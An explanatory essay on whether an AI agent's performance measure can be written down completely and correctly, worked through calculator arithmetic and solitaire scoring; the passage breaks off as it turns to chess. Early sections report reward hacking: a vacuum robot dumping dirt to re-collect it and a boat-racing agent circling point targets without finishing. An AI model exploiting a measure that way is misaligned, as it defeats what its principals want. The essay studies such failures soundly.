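# When can an AI agent's performance measure be written down completely and correctly?

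## What a performance measure is, and what "complete" and "correct" mean

A performance measure is a rule that scores what happens in an artificial agent's environment, and so defines what the agent should achieve. The measure for a chess program fits on one line: a win scores 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0. Nobody has written a measure like this for a taxi driver, because passengers, other road users and the taxi company care about many things. Every list of those things omits something or doesn't specify how much of one to give up for another. Designers still have to supply a measure, and a capable system then pursues it as written, even where it is wrong.

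### Agents and task environments

*Artificial Intelligence* (Russell and Norvig, 2021), a widely used textbook, supplies most of the vocabulary. It defines an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators, the parts with which it changes things. People, robots and programs can all be agents. An agent in this sense need not act for someone else, as Russell points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, but people who design artificial agents mostly do so on somebody's behalf. That person or group is the principal, a term economists and lawyers use for whoever delegates a task.

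An agent's task environment is the problem it is set, and consists of the performance measure, the surroundings, what the agent can do and what it can sense. The performance measure assigns a score to any sequence of states of the environment, so it covers the whole history and not only the final state. It scores what happens in the world rather than the agent's view of it. *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter in the textbook's previous edition, justifies this by observing that an agent scored on its own opinion of its performance could get a perfect score by deluding itself.

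Russell and Norvig define a rational agent as one that selects the action it expects to maximize its performance measure, given what it has perceived and what it knew at the start. Rationality is therefore relative to the measure, and an agent with a badly chosen measure can be perfectly rational and still do a great deal of damage.

### The vacuum cleaner

Russell and Norvig describe a robot vacuum cleaner on a floor of two squares, A and B, each of them clean or dirty. The robot senses which square it is on and whether there is dirt there. It can move left, move right or suck up dirt. Its designer has to decide how to score it.

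One proposal is to count the dirt the robot collects during a shift. This measure is flawed if the robot can also empty its bag onto the floor, because the best policy is then to collect the dirt, dump it and collect it again. If squares A and B each start with one unit of dirt and the robot runs for 1,000 time steps, cleaning both squares collects two units, while staying on A and alternately sucking up and dumping the dirt collects 500.

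Russell and Norvig suggest awarding one point for each clean square at each time step instead, perhaps with a penalty for electricity and noise. If clean squares are counted after every action, the first robot now scores 1,998 out of a possible 2,000, and the one that dumps its dirt scores 500. Their general rule is to score what one wants to be achieved in the environment, not how one thinks the agent should behave. Collecting dirt is a behavior that usually leads to a clean floor, so the amount collected is a proxy, a quantity that stands in for what the principal wants because it is easier to measure. Decision analysts, who help organizations choose between options, have long treated proxies as a distinct type of measure. *Selecting Attributes to Measure the Achievement of Objectives* (2005) lists them alongside natural and constructed measures, and says that any measure should be unambiguous,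 comprehensive, direct, operational and understandable.

The dumping trick works only if the robot can dump dirt. In the version of the example that Russell and Norvig analyze in detail, the robot can only move left, move right and suck, and clean squares stay clean. The total amount of dirt in the bag and on the floor therefore stays constant, so the first measure still favors a robot that ends with a clean floor, though it gives no credit for finishing early. Adding a single action, dumping, makes this nearly harmless measure absurd.

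Scoring one point per clean square at each step also leaves a choice open. Suppose that dirt keeps coming back. One robot keeps exactly one square clean for all 1,000 steps. Another keeps both squares clean for 500 steps, then rests for 500 while both are dirty. Each scores 1,000, with the same average cleanliness. An owner whose guests arrive without warning might prefer the first robot, and an owner who is out half the day might prefer the second. A designer could add a bonus point for every step on which at least one square is clean, which would put the first robot ahead by 2,000 to 1,500. A bonus for every step on which both are clean would instead put the second ahead by 1,500 to 1,000. Facts about floors aren't enough to choose between these measures. Russell and Norvig leave as an exercise for the reader the same question about a reckless life of highs and lows versus a safe but humdrum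 one, and about an economy where everyone lives in moderate poverty versus one where some live in plenty and others are very poor.

### The standard model and King Midas

Most AI research has taken the performance measure as given. People supply a fixed objective and the machine optimizes it, which Russell and Norvig call the standard model. Other fields use the same approach. Control engineers minimize a cost function, statisticians minimize a loss function, and economists maximize utility or some measure of social welfare. Russell and Norvig credit the standard model with guiding AI research since the field began, but think it is probably the wrong model in the long run because it assumes that people can supply a fully specified objective.

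The mathematician Norbert Wiener raised this worry before the textbook did, in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He had watched programs learn to beat their programmers at checkers, and he considered what happens when such a machine acts too fast for anyone to step in. People then need to be certain beforehand, he wrote, that the purpose they give the machine is the one they want, and not "merely a colorful imitation of it". In one of his examples, a bottle factory is programmed for maximum productivity, and its owner goes bankrupt on a huge stock of unsalable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. In another, a machine trained on war games may win on points at the cost of national survival, if the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants.

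Arthur Samuel, who wrote the best-known of the checkers programs, disagreed in the same journal a few months later. "A machine is not a genie", he wrote, in a passage that Today in Science History reproduces. He argued that a machine has no will, and that its apparent intentions are the programmer's or follow from them. This argument has some force against fears of machine rebellion, but little against the bottle factory example, where the machine can go wrong without a will. If a machine's output comes only from what people put into it, their errors will affect the output too.

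Russell and Norvig illustrate Wiener's warning with the story of King Midas, and they call putting the wrong purpose into a machine "the King Midas problem". Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and his food, drink and family turned to gold too. His wish was a measure with only one term. He had not thought to mention the other things he valued because nothing had threatened them before.

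Russell and Norvig divide tasks roughly into artificially defined ones and real-world ones. Artificially defined tasks, such as chess or finding the shortest path through a network, come with an objective built in, and the standard model works for them. In the real world, specifying the objective "completely and correctly" becomes more and more difficult. For example, a self-driving car with a strict goal of safety would stay in the garage, so somebody has to decide how much risk to accept for a given amount of progress. The legal paper *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) also treats the autonomous vehicle as the case where the ideal of a perfect specification fails.

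Whether an environment is artificial or real is only a rough guide to how hard a task is to specify. A robot that inspects parts on a conveyor belt works in the physical world, but *Intelligent Agents* calls its environment simple because the lighting never varies, the parts are all familiar, and the robot can only accept or reject them. A program that picks news stories for readers and sells advertising operates entirely on the internet, yet its task is much harder to specify. The difficulty of playing a game is also a poor guide, since it took decades of research to make programs play chess well even though the scoring rule was never in doubt.

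Russell and Norvig also distinguish two ways a measure can be unknown. The designer may not know how to write it down correctly, or may not know what the user wants. For example, a taxi driver cannot tell in advance whether a new passenger wants a leisurely trip or a fast one, and copies of the same software go to thousands of people with different tastes. Russell proposes building machines that treat the objective as unknown and learn about it from people.

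Many current systems also have a gap between the performance measure and the signal that trains them. A reward function scores a learning agent step by step, and it may or may not equal the performance measure. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) describes a boat-racing game in which OpenAI rewarded an agent for points. The agent scored highly by circling around the targets that gave points, and never finished the race. Today's general-purpose models often have no single reward function to inspect. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), developers train them in stages with different and partly conflicting objectives, because it is hard to write one objective that captures everything they want.

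### What the two words mean

Russell and Norvig use "completely and correctly" without defining either word. The definitions below are one reading of the phrase. They use the term "attribute" to mean a feature of an outcome that the principal cares about, such as safety, time or cost.

A measure is *complete* if it includes every attribute that the principal cares about and the agent can affect. Let C be the set of attributes the principal cares about, R the set the agent can affect, and M the set the measure includes. The measure is complete when C ∩ R ⊆ M. An attribute that is in both C and R but not in M is an omitted attribute.

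A measure is *correct* if it ranks outcomes, and gambles over outcomes, as the principal would on reflection. This requires that the principal would prefer whichever of any two gambles has the higher expected score, and would be indifferent if their expected scores are equal.

The gambles are included because agents act without knowing what will happen, and two measures can rank all certain outcomes the same way but rank gambles differently. For example, the vacuum cleaner's owner might have to choose between a sure 1,000 points and a coin flip between 0 and 2,000. A measure that counts points rates the two equally. A measure that takes the square root of the total ranks certain outcomes in the same order, but it gives the sure thing 31.6 and the coin flip an average of 22.4. At most one of these measures is correct for a given owner.

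"On reflection" is there because people's actions don't always match what they want. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) gives the example of a chess player who blunders into a forced loss. An observer who assumed perfect rationality would conclude that the player wanted to lose. Reflection may not settle what people want, however, since Russell and Norvig allow that one person's preferences may contradict each other, as may a group's. If reflection produces no ranking, there is nothing for a measure to match, and a designer who writes a measure anyway is deciding for the principal.

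A performance measure scores every sequence of states by definition, so it can have no gaps and still be incomplete in this sense. The count of collected dirt is an example. Contracts have a similar problem. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain that an ideal contract would specify the agent's reward for every action in every state of the world. A promise to pay $200 for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday looks complete, but the parties do not intend it to require delivery after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or payment for rotten peas. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that reward functions are incomplete for much the same reasons, and conclude that misspecified rewards are routine and largely unavoidable. Designers cannot think of every circumstance, covering the ones they do think of takes effort, and for some of what they want, no known technique gives a usable training signal.

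Software engineers face this problem when they write requirements. Meyer (2019), in *Are my requirements complete?*, distinguishes whether a specification defines a response to every class of input from whether it contains everything the customers wanted. An engineer can usually establish the first, although no general procedure settles it for every specification. Checking the second would require a fuller description of what the customers wanted, which would itself have to be checked for completeness.

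A performance measure can be short even when it covers too many possibilities to list. Russell and Norvig put the number of entries in a lookup table for playing chess at no fewer than 10<sup>150</sup>, against fewer than 10<sup>80</sup> atoms in the observable universe, yet the rule for scoring a finished game fits on one line because only the result matters. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) holds that a mathematically complete utility function, a formal measure of value for any possible condition, is fundamentally impossible because no physical computer could map and evaluate all the possibilities. The chess example shows that the number of possibilities cannot be the whole obstacle. The paper's stronger point is that simple measures leave out countless unstated constraints and dependencies, and how much this matters depends on the agent.

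Completeness depends on the agent because of R. No measure lists everything people care about, but a measure only has to cover the things the agent can affect. The vacuum cleaner that can only move and suck affects the floor, the electricity bill and the noise level, and a designer can write those down. If it gains an arm and can close doors, its best way to collect points for clean squares may be to shut the family out of the room. The measure is then incomplete, even though neither it nor the family's wishes have changed. Russell likewise considers the standard model applicable only where people can specify the relevant objectives completely and correctly "within the machine's scope of action". A chess program's measure would also become incomplete if the program could act beyond the board.

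Two faults recur in the cases from calculators to personal assistants. One is leaving out an attribute the principal cares about, as Midas did. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) includes this fault in a formal model, on the grounds that nobody can feasibly list for a robot everything a person cares about. Leaving out an attribute usually makes a measure incorrect as well as incomplete, because two outcomes that differ only in that attribute get the same score even though the principal prefers one of them. The exception is an attribute that can't change independently of those already scored. For example, if a cleaning robot can't dump dirt, the amount in its bag and the amount on the floor can't change independently.

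The other fault is an unsettled exchange rate. An exchange rate is how much of one attribute the principal would give up for a unit of another, such as minutes of travel for a lower risk of injury, or a clean floor this morning for a clean floor tonight. A measure that includes every attribute but gets the rates wrong is complete but incorrect. The designer cannot avoid choosing rates. Adding up clean squares over time, for example, counts a clean square in the morning the same as one in the evening, whether or not anybody asked the owner. Finding an omitted attribute requires knowing what the agent might do, whereas an exchange rate has to come from the principal, who may never have had to think about it.

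## Calculators: correctness fixed by arithmetic

A pocket calculator is barely an agent. In *Intelligent Agents*, Russell and Norvig say that one could view it as choosing to display "4" after receiving "2 + 2 =", but that this would hardly help anybody understand calculators. Its performance measure is the easiest kind, with a score of 1 for the right answer and 0 for anything else.

The keys a user presses determine the correct answer, so the performance measure doesn't depend on the user's tastes. Apart from using a little time and battery power, a calculator changes only its display, so it has almost no other effects that the measure could omit. Anyone who doubts an answer can check it, for example by multiplying a quotient by the divisor.

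If every wrong answer scores 0, an error in the tenth digit scores the same as an answer a thousand times too large, though few people would consider the two equally bad. This doesn't matter as long as the calculator can always give the right answer and score 1, because it never has to choose between wrong answers.

### The rounding rule

The measure still has to define the right answer when the true one doesn't fit. Dividing 2 by 3 gives endless sixes, and a machine has room for only so many digits. Almost all computers follow IEEE 754, a standard for floating-point arithmetic, in which a number consists of a fixed count of significant digits and an exponent that places the point. IEEE (2019), the engineering association that publishes the standard, requires each basic operation to return what it would return if it first computed the result to infinite precision and then rounded it. For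 inputs x and y and an operation ∘, such as addition or division, the measure is:

score = 1 if output = rnd(x ∘ y), and 0 otherwise

Here rnd means rounding to the nearest number the format can represent. The gap between two neighboring representable numbers is a unit in the last place, or ulp. Unless the result is too large for the format, the nearest representable number is at most half a gap away, so |output − (x ∘ y)| ≤ ½ ulp.

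That bound alone would allow two answers when the true result falls exactly halfway between neighbors. The standard's default is to choose the one whose last digit is even, so every pair of inputs has one correct output. Programmers can instead choose to round up, down or toward zero, and each of those rules also gives one output. A rule this exact can serve as the goal of a machine-checked proof.

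### Why 0.1 + 0.2 isn't 0.3

Many programming languages print 0.30000000000000004 for 0.1 + 0.2. They usually store numbers with 53 binary digits, but neither 0.1 nor 0.2 has a finite binary form, just as 1/3 has no finite decimal form. The arithmetic is easiest to follow in units of 2<sup>−54</sup>, the gap between representable numbers near 0.3.

| | True value | Value in the machine |
|---|---|---|
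| 0.1 | 1,801,439,850,948,198.4 | 1,801,439,850,948,198.5 |
| 0.2 | 3,602,879,701,896,396.8 | 3,602,879,701,896,397 |
| Sum before rounding | 5,404,319,552,844,595.2 | 5,404,319,552,844,595.5 |
| Sum after rounding | 5,404,319,552,844,595 | 5,404,319,552,844,596 |

The numbers a machine can store are closer together when they are smaller, so it can store 0.1 with a fraction of a unit. Near 0.3 it can store only whole units, and the sum of the stored values of 0.1 and 0.2 lies exactly halfway between two of them. As *Why does 0.1 plus 0.2 equal 0.30000000000000004* (2023) explains, the machine rounds the tie to the even number of units, which here is the one further from 0.3.

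Each step obeys the standard. The machine rounds 0.1 and 0.2 correctly, then adds the stored numbers with an error of exactly half a unit. But the final answer is 0.8 units from 0.3, and a closer number was available. The Python documentation's *Floating Point Arithmetic* correctly states that this is "not a bug in Python". Boehm (2020), in *Towards an API for the Real Numbers*, observes that non-experts see such results as bugs and considers this arguably quite reasonable.

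Different users need different things from computer arithmetic. An engineer simulating airflow starts from measurements accurate to only a few digits and wants billions of operations per second, while someone adding up a bill wants the answer they would get on paper. IEEE 754 defines the correct result of each operation from the numbers it receives, but the person with the bill cares about the whole calculation they typed. Correct rounding at every step is usually a good proxy for getting that calculation right.

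Floating-point arithmetic can fail badly, though. Boehm's example is π/2 − arctan(10<sup>20</sup>), which is almost exactly 10<sup>−20</sup>. Floating-point arithmetic returns 0 because the two numbers agree in more than 60 binary digits and the format keeps only 53. Decimal arithmetic would fix 0.1 + 0.2 but would not remove the problem. According to *Arithmetic in the Android M Calculator*, most conventional calculators keep the first 10 to 20 significant digits of each number, and a calculator that keeps only 12 decimal digits turns 1 ÷ 3 × 3 into 0.999999999999.

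### The table-maker's dilemma

Rounding correctly is harder for functions such as the exponential, the logarithm and the sine. A machine cannot compute their exact values in a finite number of steps, so it computes an approximation and rounds that. If the true value lies very close to a point where the rounding changes, a tiny error in the approximation can make the machine round the wrong way. The mathematician William Kahan coined the term "table-maker's dilemma" for the problem of knowing how many digits to compute before it is safe to round.

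*Accuracy of Mathematical Functions in Julia* (2025) gives the example of computing e<sup>1.46875</sup> in a format with only 8 binary digits, rounding toward zero. The true value is about 4.34380, which lies between the adjacent representable numbers 4.34375 and 4.375, so the right answer is 4.34375. The usual series for the exponential, 1 + x + x²/2 + x³/6 + …, gives about 4.34370 when stopped after the x<sup>8</sup> term. This is only 0.0001 too low, but it is below 4.34375, so it rounds down to 4.3125. Adding the x<sup>9</sup> term gives the right answer.

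No known formula gives the number of digits a program needs to compute to round a result correctly. *The Table Maker's Dilemma*, by Lefèvre and Muller, describes a search on about 100 workstations for the inputs that need the most digits. Among the logarithms of numbers between e<sup>4</sup> and e<sup>8</sup>, they found one whose first 53 binary digits are followed by 61 ones in a row, so a program needs 115 binary digits to be sure of rounding it correctly.

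Such searches have since answered the question for functions of one input in 64-bit binary arithmetic, the most common format. In *A problem left unsolved by Jean-Michel*, Zimmermann (2025) reports settling the last three functions, the sine, cosine and tangent, by checking about 2<sup>62</sup> inputs for each. The result doesn't carry over to other formats. The list of solved cases in *Correct Rounding of Elementary Functions in IEEE754 Formats*, updated in July 2026, also doesn't yet include functions of two inputs, such as x<sup>y</sup>.

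Computing extra digits takes time even when the worst case is known. Many libraries use a method that Abraham Ziv proposed in 1991, described in *Ziv* (Lee, Hwang and Lee, 2026). The program first computes a quick approximation and a bound on its error. If every number within that bound rounds the same way, it returns the result. Otherwise it starts again with more digits. Most results come quickly, but a few take much longer. *Le projet CORE-MATH* (2022) cites measurements in which the slowest exponential in an older library took 6,500 times as long as the average one. The ratio was 6.6 in a later library, whose programmers knew the worst cases.

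Correct rounding still takes extra time in recent code. Anderson, Cornea and colleagues at Intel (2026) compared correctly rounded functions with versions accurate only to within one ulp in *Correctly Rounded Functions For Vector Applications*. The less accurate versions took 56% as long for 2<sup>x</sup> and 55% as long for the logarithm.

A designer therefore has to decide how much computing time to allow for a correct last digit, and arithmetic doesn't determine the answer. The 2019 standard recommends correct rounding for these functions but doesn't require it. Anderson and colleagues think the next revision, due in 2029, might make correct rounding mandatory, and Lee and colleagues expect it to do so for a core set of functions.

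### An exact calculator

Hans Boehm, a computer scientist at Google, set a different measure for the calculator on Android phones. His one hard requirement is that the error in the displayed result must always be less than one unit in the last digit. This is looser than IEEE 754, since 2/3 may end in either 6 or 7, but much stricter in that it applies to the whole expression, however long, and to as many digits as the user scrolls through.

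The looser limit avoids the table-maker's dilemma. If the true value lies almost exactly between two values the calculator can display, both are acceptable, and the program can stop without finding out which is closer.

To meet the requirement, Boehm stores each number as a procedure, known as a recursive real, that takes any error limit and returns a fraction within that limit of the number. To find x + y with an error below 2<sup>n</sup>, the program computes x and y with errors below a quarter of 2<sup>n</sup>, adds them, and rounds the sum to a multiple of 2<sup>n</sup>. Rounding adds an error of at most half of 2<sup>n</sup>, so the total stays below the limit. In more complicated expressions, the program likewise computes the inputs to each step as precisely as that step requires. For example, getting even the first digit of tan(arctan(10<sup>100</sup>)) right takes about 100 digits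 of the arctangent.

The weakness of this method is testing whether two numbers are equal. If they differ, computing more digits eventually shows it, but if they are equal, the comparison never ends. A plain version of the method cannot establish that 4 equals 4, and it would work on 1 ÷ 0 forever. This problem can't be solved in general. For any computer program, we can define a number between 0 and 1 whose nth binary digit is 1 if the program is still running after n steps and 0 if it has stopped. The number equals 1 only if the program never stops, and no general method can determine whether a program stops.

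Boehm points out that nobody can enter that number on a calculator, but ordinary keys can also produce troublesome numbers. For example, 1 − e<sup>−e<sup>1000</sup></sup> differs from 1 only after more digits than there are atoms in the universe.

*Small-data computing* (2017) describes the first Android calculator with exact arithmetic. It showed the square of √17 as 17.000000, followed by as many zeros as the user scrolled through, and some users complained. The 2020 version labels numbers where it can, for instance as a fraction times π or a fraction times √17. Theorems about irrational numbers then guarantee that many comparisons will finish. The square of √17 now appears as 17, and sin(65°) − sin(115°) as 0. The labels don't cover π², so the program still can't determine that π² − π² is exactly 0.

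Boehm gave up speed, a guarantee that every calculation finishes, and a general way to test whether two numbers are equal. His arithmetic is usually orders of magnitude slower than floating point, and calculations have to run in the background with a time limit. These would be serious defects in a weather model, but they hardly matter on a phone, because people will happily wait a few thousandths of a second for correct digits. Boehm says that the app had passed 500 million installations, and that users no longer reported inaccurate results or complained about slow calculations.

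### Faulty devices and faulty measures

In 1994 it emerged that Intel's Pentium processor got certain divisions wrong because a table in its division circuit lacked several entries. Dividing 4,195,835 by 3,145,727 gave 1.33373907 instead of 1.33382045. Multiplying the Pentium's answer by 3,145,727 gives 4,195,579, which is 256 too few, so anyone could confirm the fault by hand. *A New Look at the Table-Maker's Dilemma* (Devor, 2025) mentions the Pentium fault among the rare computing errors that made headlines and rocked stock markets.

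The measure was correct, because IEEE 754 already defined the right quotient. The chip failed to return it, so the remedy was a new chip. For 0.1 + 0.2, however, the chip does exactly what the standard requires. A user who dislikes the answer would get it again from any other chip that follows the standard, so only a different measure, such as Boehm's, would help.

It isn't always obvious which kind of fault a result shows. Devor also uses the word "bug" for the slightly wrong results that many mathematical functions return because of the table-maker's dilemma. Whether these are errors depends on the rule in force. The Java programming language allows exponentials and logarithms to be off by up to one ulp, so a result off by 0.6 ulp is acceptable in Java but wrong under correct rounding. Boehm found a fault in execution, like the Pentium's, when he used his exact arithmetic to test Java's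 functions. One of them, hypot, which computes √(x² + y²), exceeded Java's own error limit.

### What the keys mean

All of this assumes that the input stands for one definite calculation, but 6÷2(1+2) can stand for two. If division and multiplication rank equally and are done from left to right, it means (6÷2) × 3, which is 9. If a number written directly against a bracket belongs with the bracket, it means 6 ÷ (2 × 3), which is 1. Calculators differ in which convention they follow. IEEE 754 doesn't settle which is correct, because it leaves programming languages to specify which operations an expression stands for.

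A calculator that shows 9 for 6 ÷ 2(1 + 2) has made no mistake in arithmetic, even if the user meant the reading that gives 1. Its designer chose a convention for the order of operations, and that convention makes the performance measure wrong for this user. The expression has few possible readings, and the user can rule one out by adding another pair of brackets.

The percent key causes the same trouble. Ten percent is 0.1, but 10% + 10% could be 0.2, or 0.11 if the second part means "and a tenth more". The sine of 30 is 0.5 if the user means degrees and about −0.988 if they mean radians. After Boehm made the arithmetic exact, the remaining complaints about incorrect results were mostly about angles and how the calculator interprets expressions.

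## Solitaire: exact rules, and a choice of what to score

Solitaire players can agree on every rule and still want different things from a game. Klondike, the best-known version, came with Microsoft Windows. People played the Windows game 100 million times a day in 2020, according to *The Winnability of Klondike Solitaire and Many Other Patience Games* (Blake and Gent, 2026).

The player deals 28 cards into seven piles, with one card in the first pile, two in the second and so on up to seven. Only the top card of each pile is face up. The other 24 cards form the stock. The goal is to move all 52 cards onto four foundations, one for each suit, in order from ace to king. In the piles, a face-up card can go onto a card one rank higher and of the opposite color, such as a red 6 on a black 7, and a run of such cards can move together. When a face-down card is uncovered, the player turns it up.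 Only a king can fill an empty space. The player can also turn over cards from the stock, usually three at a time, and play the top one. The common version allows unlimited passes through the stock.

The obvious performance measure takes one line:

score = 1 if all 52 cards end up on the foundations, and 0 otherwise

Solitaire has one player, the rules define which moves are legal, and anyone looking at the table can see whether the foundations are full. Apart from taking up time, the game affects only the cards.

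A loss is harder to recognize than a win. With unlimited passes through the stock, there is nearly always another legal move, so people give up when they stop making progress. The measure is still complete because an abandoned game scores 0, but a program needs a rule for when to stop. Milas (2025), in *Playing Klondike Solitaire variants with stochastic simulations*, mostly stopped games after 1,000 moves and counted them as losses. With a limit of 10,000 moves, one of the programs won 24 of 10,000 games after move 1,000, so the lower limit would have reduced its win rate by about a quarter of a percentage point.

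### Hard to play, easy to score

At the start of a game, the player cannot see 45 of the 52 cards, and those 45 could be in about 10<sup>56</sup> different orders. The right move often depends on a hidden card. This makes Klondike hard to play well, but success is still easy to define because the foundations are either full at the end or not.

Some serious players prefer thoughtful solitaire, which follows the usual rules except that the player knows where every card is from the start. Success is defined just as exactly, but the game is still hard because there are far too many possible sequences of moves to check. Yan, Diaconis and colleagues (2004), in *Solitaire*, report that a former president of the American Mathematical Society, whom Milas identifies as Irving Kaplansky, carefully played and recorded 2,000 games of it. He took about 20 minutes over each and won 36.6% of them.

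Yan and colleagues then wrote programs to play the same version. The simplest chose its moves using part of the Windows scoring system, which gave 5 points for moving a card from a pile to a foundation or from the stock to a pile, and took away 10 for moving a card back off a foundation. The program chose the move with the most points, used further rules to break ties, and won 13.05% of 10,000 games. Yan and colleagues used the points only to guide its play and judged it by its wins. They changed the points where they thought this would help, for example by giving none for moving a king while its matching queen was still face down in a pile.

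They improved the program with a method called rollout. Before each move, the new program tries every legal move in simulation and uses the rule of thumb to play out the rest of the game. If any simulated game ends in a win, the program makes the move that led there. This raised the win rate to 31.20%. The improved program can then replace the rule of thumb in the simulations, which gives a stronger program, and this step can be repeated. After five rounds the program won 70.20% of 200 games, but it took an hour and 45 minutes per game, compared with about a fiftieth of a second for the rule of thumb. The definition of a win stayed the same throughout, and all the extra computing went into finding better moves.

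### Winnable deals and win rates

Yan and colleagues called it "one of the embarrassments of applied mathematics" that nobody could determine the odds of winning solitaire. Those odds can mean the win rate, which is the share of games that a particular player wins. They can also mean the winnable share, which is the share of deals that at least one legal sequence of moves would win, whether or not any player would find it.

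Blake and Gent estimated the share of winnable deals with a program, Solvitaire, that is given the position of every card. It tries legal moves, backing up from dead ends, until it wins or has ruled out every way of playing. Only in the second case does it classify the deal as unwinnable. From a million random deals, they put the winnable share at 81.945%, give or take 0.084 percentage points, when the player turns over three cards at a time. They could not settle 157 of the deals, so they calculated the range once counting them all as winnable and once counting them all as unwinnable. When the player turns over one card at a time, the winnable share is 90.480%.

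The figures below are all for turning over three cards at a time, with unlimited passes through the stock.

| Percentage | What it counts | Does the player know the hidden cards? |
|---|---|---|
| 13.05% | Games won by Yan and colleagues' rule of thumb, out of 10,000 | Yes |
| 36.6% | Games won by the human expert, out of 2,000 | Yes |
| 44.40% | Games won by Milas's most successful program, out of 1,000 | No |
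| 70.20% | Games won by Yan and colleagues' program after five rounds of rollout, out of 200 | Yes |
| 81.945% | Deals that some legal sequence of moves would win, estimated by Blake and Gent | Yes |

No player can win an unwinnable deal, so the share of deals that are winnable is an upper limit on any long-run win rate under the same rules. The gap between 70.20% and 81.945% is only a rough estimate of how much Yan and colleagues' program could have improved. They tested it on only 200 games, so their margin of error was more than 8 percentage points. Their rules were also slightly stricter, because a player had to move all the face-up cards in a pile together, while Blake and Gent let a player move some of them, so the upper limit for the stricter game may be lower.

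Milas's programs played the ordinary game, with the cards hidden. The most successful one chose its moves by simulating many ways the game might continue, with different possibilities for the hidden cards. It won 44.40% of its games with 50 seconds per move and 32.20% with 5 seconds. A win rate therefore depends on how much time the player has, but whether a deal is winnable doesn't depend on the player at all.

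Milas divides 44.40% by the winnable share, correctly getting about 54%, and concludes that algorithms can win more than half of all winnable games. This figure doesn't show how close the program came to the best possible play, because a player who can't see the hidden cards sometimes has to guess, and will lose some winnable deals by guessing wrong. Together, Blake and Gent's result and Milas's show only that the best possible win rate for ordinary Klondike is between about 44% and 82%. The embarrassment that Yan and colleagues described therefore remains for ordinary Klondike, the game most people play, though it is over for thoughtful solitaire.

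Small changes to the rules can make the game much easier or harder without affecting the measure, because a win still means 52 cards on the foundations. Blake and Gent found that the share of winnable games rises from 82% to 95% if any card can fill an empty space. If cards within the piles have to follow suit instead of alternating in color, the share falls to 7%.

### Other ways to score the game

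All these studies score a game as won or lost, but the rules of Klondike don't require that, just as the rules of chess don't settle how many points a draw is worth. A player may feel that getting stuck after placing 45 cards on the foundations is better than getting stuck after placing three, and could score the number of cards placed there instead.

Casino scoring turns this number into money. In *Vegas Klondike*, as implemented in the computer solitaire collection PySolFC, the player pays $52 for each game, gets $5 back for every card placed on the foundations, and can go through the stock only once. The website SolitaireCat quotes a 1907 edition of *Hoyle's Games* in which a banker sells the player a pack for $52 and pays $5 a card, so the player must place at least 11 cards to win money. It also quotes a 1938 history of gambling by Herbert Asbury, which describes the payment as $5 for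 each pip showing on the foundations at the end, with a king counting as 13. The two versions pay the same, because a foundation with a 7 on top holds seven cards.

If n is the number of cards placed, the player's profit is 5n − 52 dollars, so a player breaks even at an average of 10.4 cards. The strategy that places the most cards on average therefore also makes the most money on average, but winning as many games as possible is a different aim.

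For example, suppose a player can choose between two policies, or ways of playing. Policy X wins 40% of games and places 10 cards on average when it loses. Policy Y wins 35% and places 25 cards on average when it loses. Every win places all 52 cards, so the averages per game are:

X: 0.40 × 52 + 0.60 × 10 = 26.8 cards, for a profit of 5 × 26.8 − 52 = $82

Y: 0.35 × 52 + 0.65 × 25 = 34.45 cards, for a profit of 5 × 34.45 − 52 = $120.25

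X is better for a player who wants to win, and Y is better for one who wants the money. A player might also want to make a profit as often as possible, which is the sense of "winning" in *Hoyle's Games*. If X places exactly 10 cards every time it loses, and Y exactly 25, X makes a profit in 40% of games and Y in every game.

Some players might care about both the money and the satisfaction of finishing. Suppose completing the game is worth an extra B dollars to such a player. X wins 5 percentage points more often, which is worth 0.05B per game, but earns $38.25 less, so X is better if B is more than $765. The rules of solitaire don't determine B, the player's exchange rate between money and finishing.

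The best move can depend on the measure. Beginners often move a card to the foundations as soon as they can, but a player who moves a red jack there may still need it to hold a black 10. Blake and Gent tested a version of Solvitaire that always moved cards to the foundations when it could. It failed to find a win in 120 winnable deals out of 10,000, even though it knew where every card was. A player trying to win should therefore sometimes hold a card back, even if someone playing for money might reasonably move it for the certain $5.

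Scoring only wins and losses also leaves out how long a game takes. Solvitaire won one deal of another solitaire game, Beleaguered Castle, in more than 190 million moves, which would take about six years at one move per second. Blake and Gent counted this the same as any other win because they wanted to know whether the deal was winnable. They didn't look for the shortest solution, but they note that there may well be one of about 190 moves.

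A player who wants quick wins can't score speed alone, because the fastest way to end a game is to give up immediately. One alternative is to award 1,000 points for a win and subtract a point for every move. This measure is exact, but it ranks a win that takes more than 1,000 moves below giving up at once. The player has to decide whether to accept that or make a win worth more.

The classic Windows game had its own points system, which sometimes rewarded indirect or slower play. Moving a card from the stock directly to a foundation earned 10 points, but moving it to a pile first and then to the foundation earned 15. Timed games added a bonus of 700,000 divided by the number of seconds taken, but only if the game lasted at least 30 seconds, so a player who won in 29 seconds instead of 30 missed a bonus of 23,333 points. The system did prevent players from gaining points by repeatedly taking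 a card off a foundation and putting it back, as the vacuum cleaner does when it dumps its dirt and collects it again. Removing the card lost 15 points and returning it earned only 10.

Whether the detour and the 30-second rule are faults depends on what the points are for. If the points are meant to show how well somebody plays, they are a slightly bad proxy. But they are exactly right if the player only wants the highest score the game can give.

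Any of these measures can be complete once the player has chosen what to score. A solitaire program can only move cards and use up time, so if the player cares only about winning, the measure can leave out money and speed. If the player later starts to care about speed too, adding a term for time makes the measure complete again.

The choice of score belongs to whoever the game is for. Microsoft's current solitaire app lets players pick traditional or Vegas scoring. In a casino, the house sets the stake and the payment, and it loses every dollar the player makes, so it scores the game the opposite way. Policies X and Y would both ruin the house, because they place far more than 10.4 cards on average. Allowing only one pass through the stock, as PySolFC does, protects the house by making cards harder to place. A programmer can't tell from the rules which score a player wants, but can find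 out by asking one question.

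## Chess: a complete measure as long as the agent stays on the board

Solitaire players can each choose their own scoring, but two chess players have to share one result. FIDE (2022), the international chess federation, sets the usual score in its Laws of Chess:

score = 1 for a win, ½ for a draw, and 0 for a loss

A player wins by checkmate, attacking the opponent's king so that no legal move can save it. A player also wins if the opponent resigns or, usually, runs out of time. A game is a draw if the players agree to one, if neither side can possibly give checkmate, or if the player to move has no legal move but their king isn't under attack.

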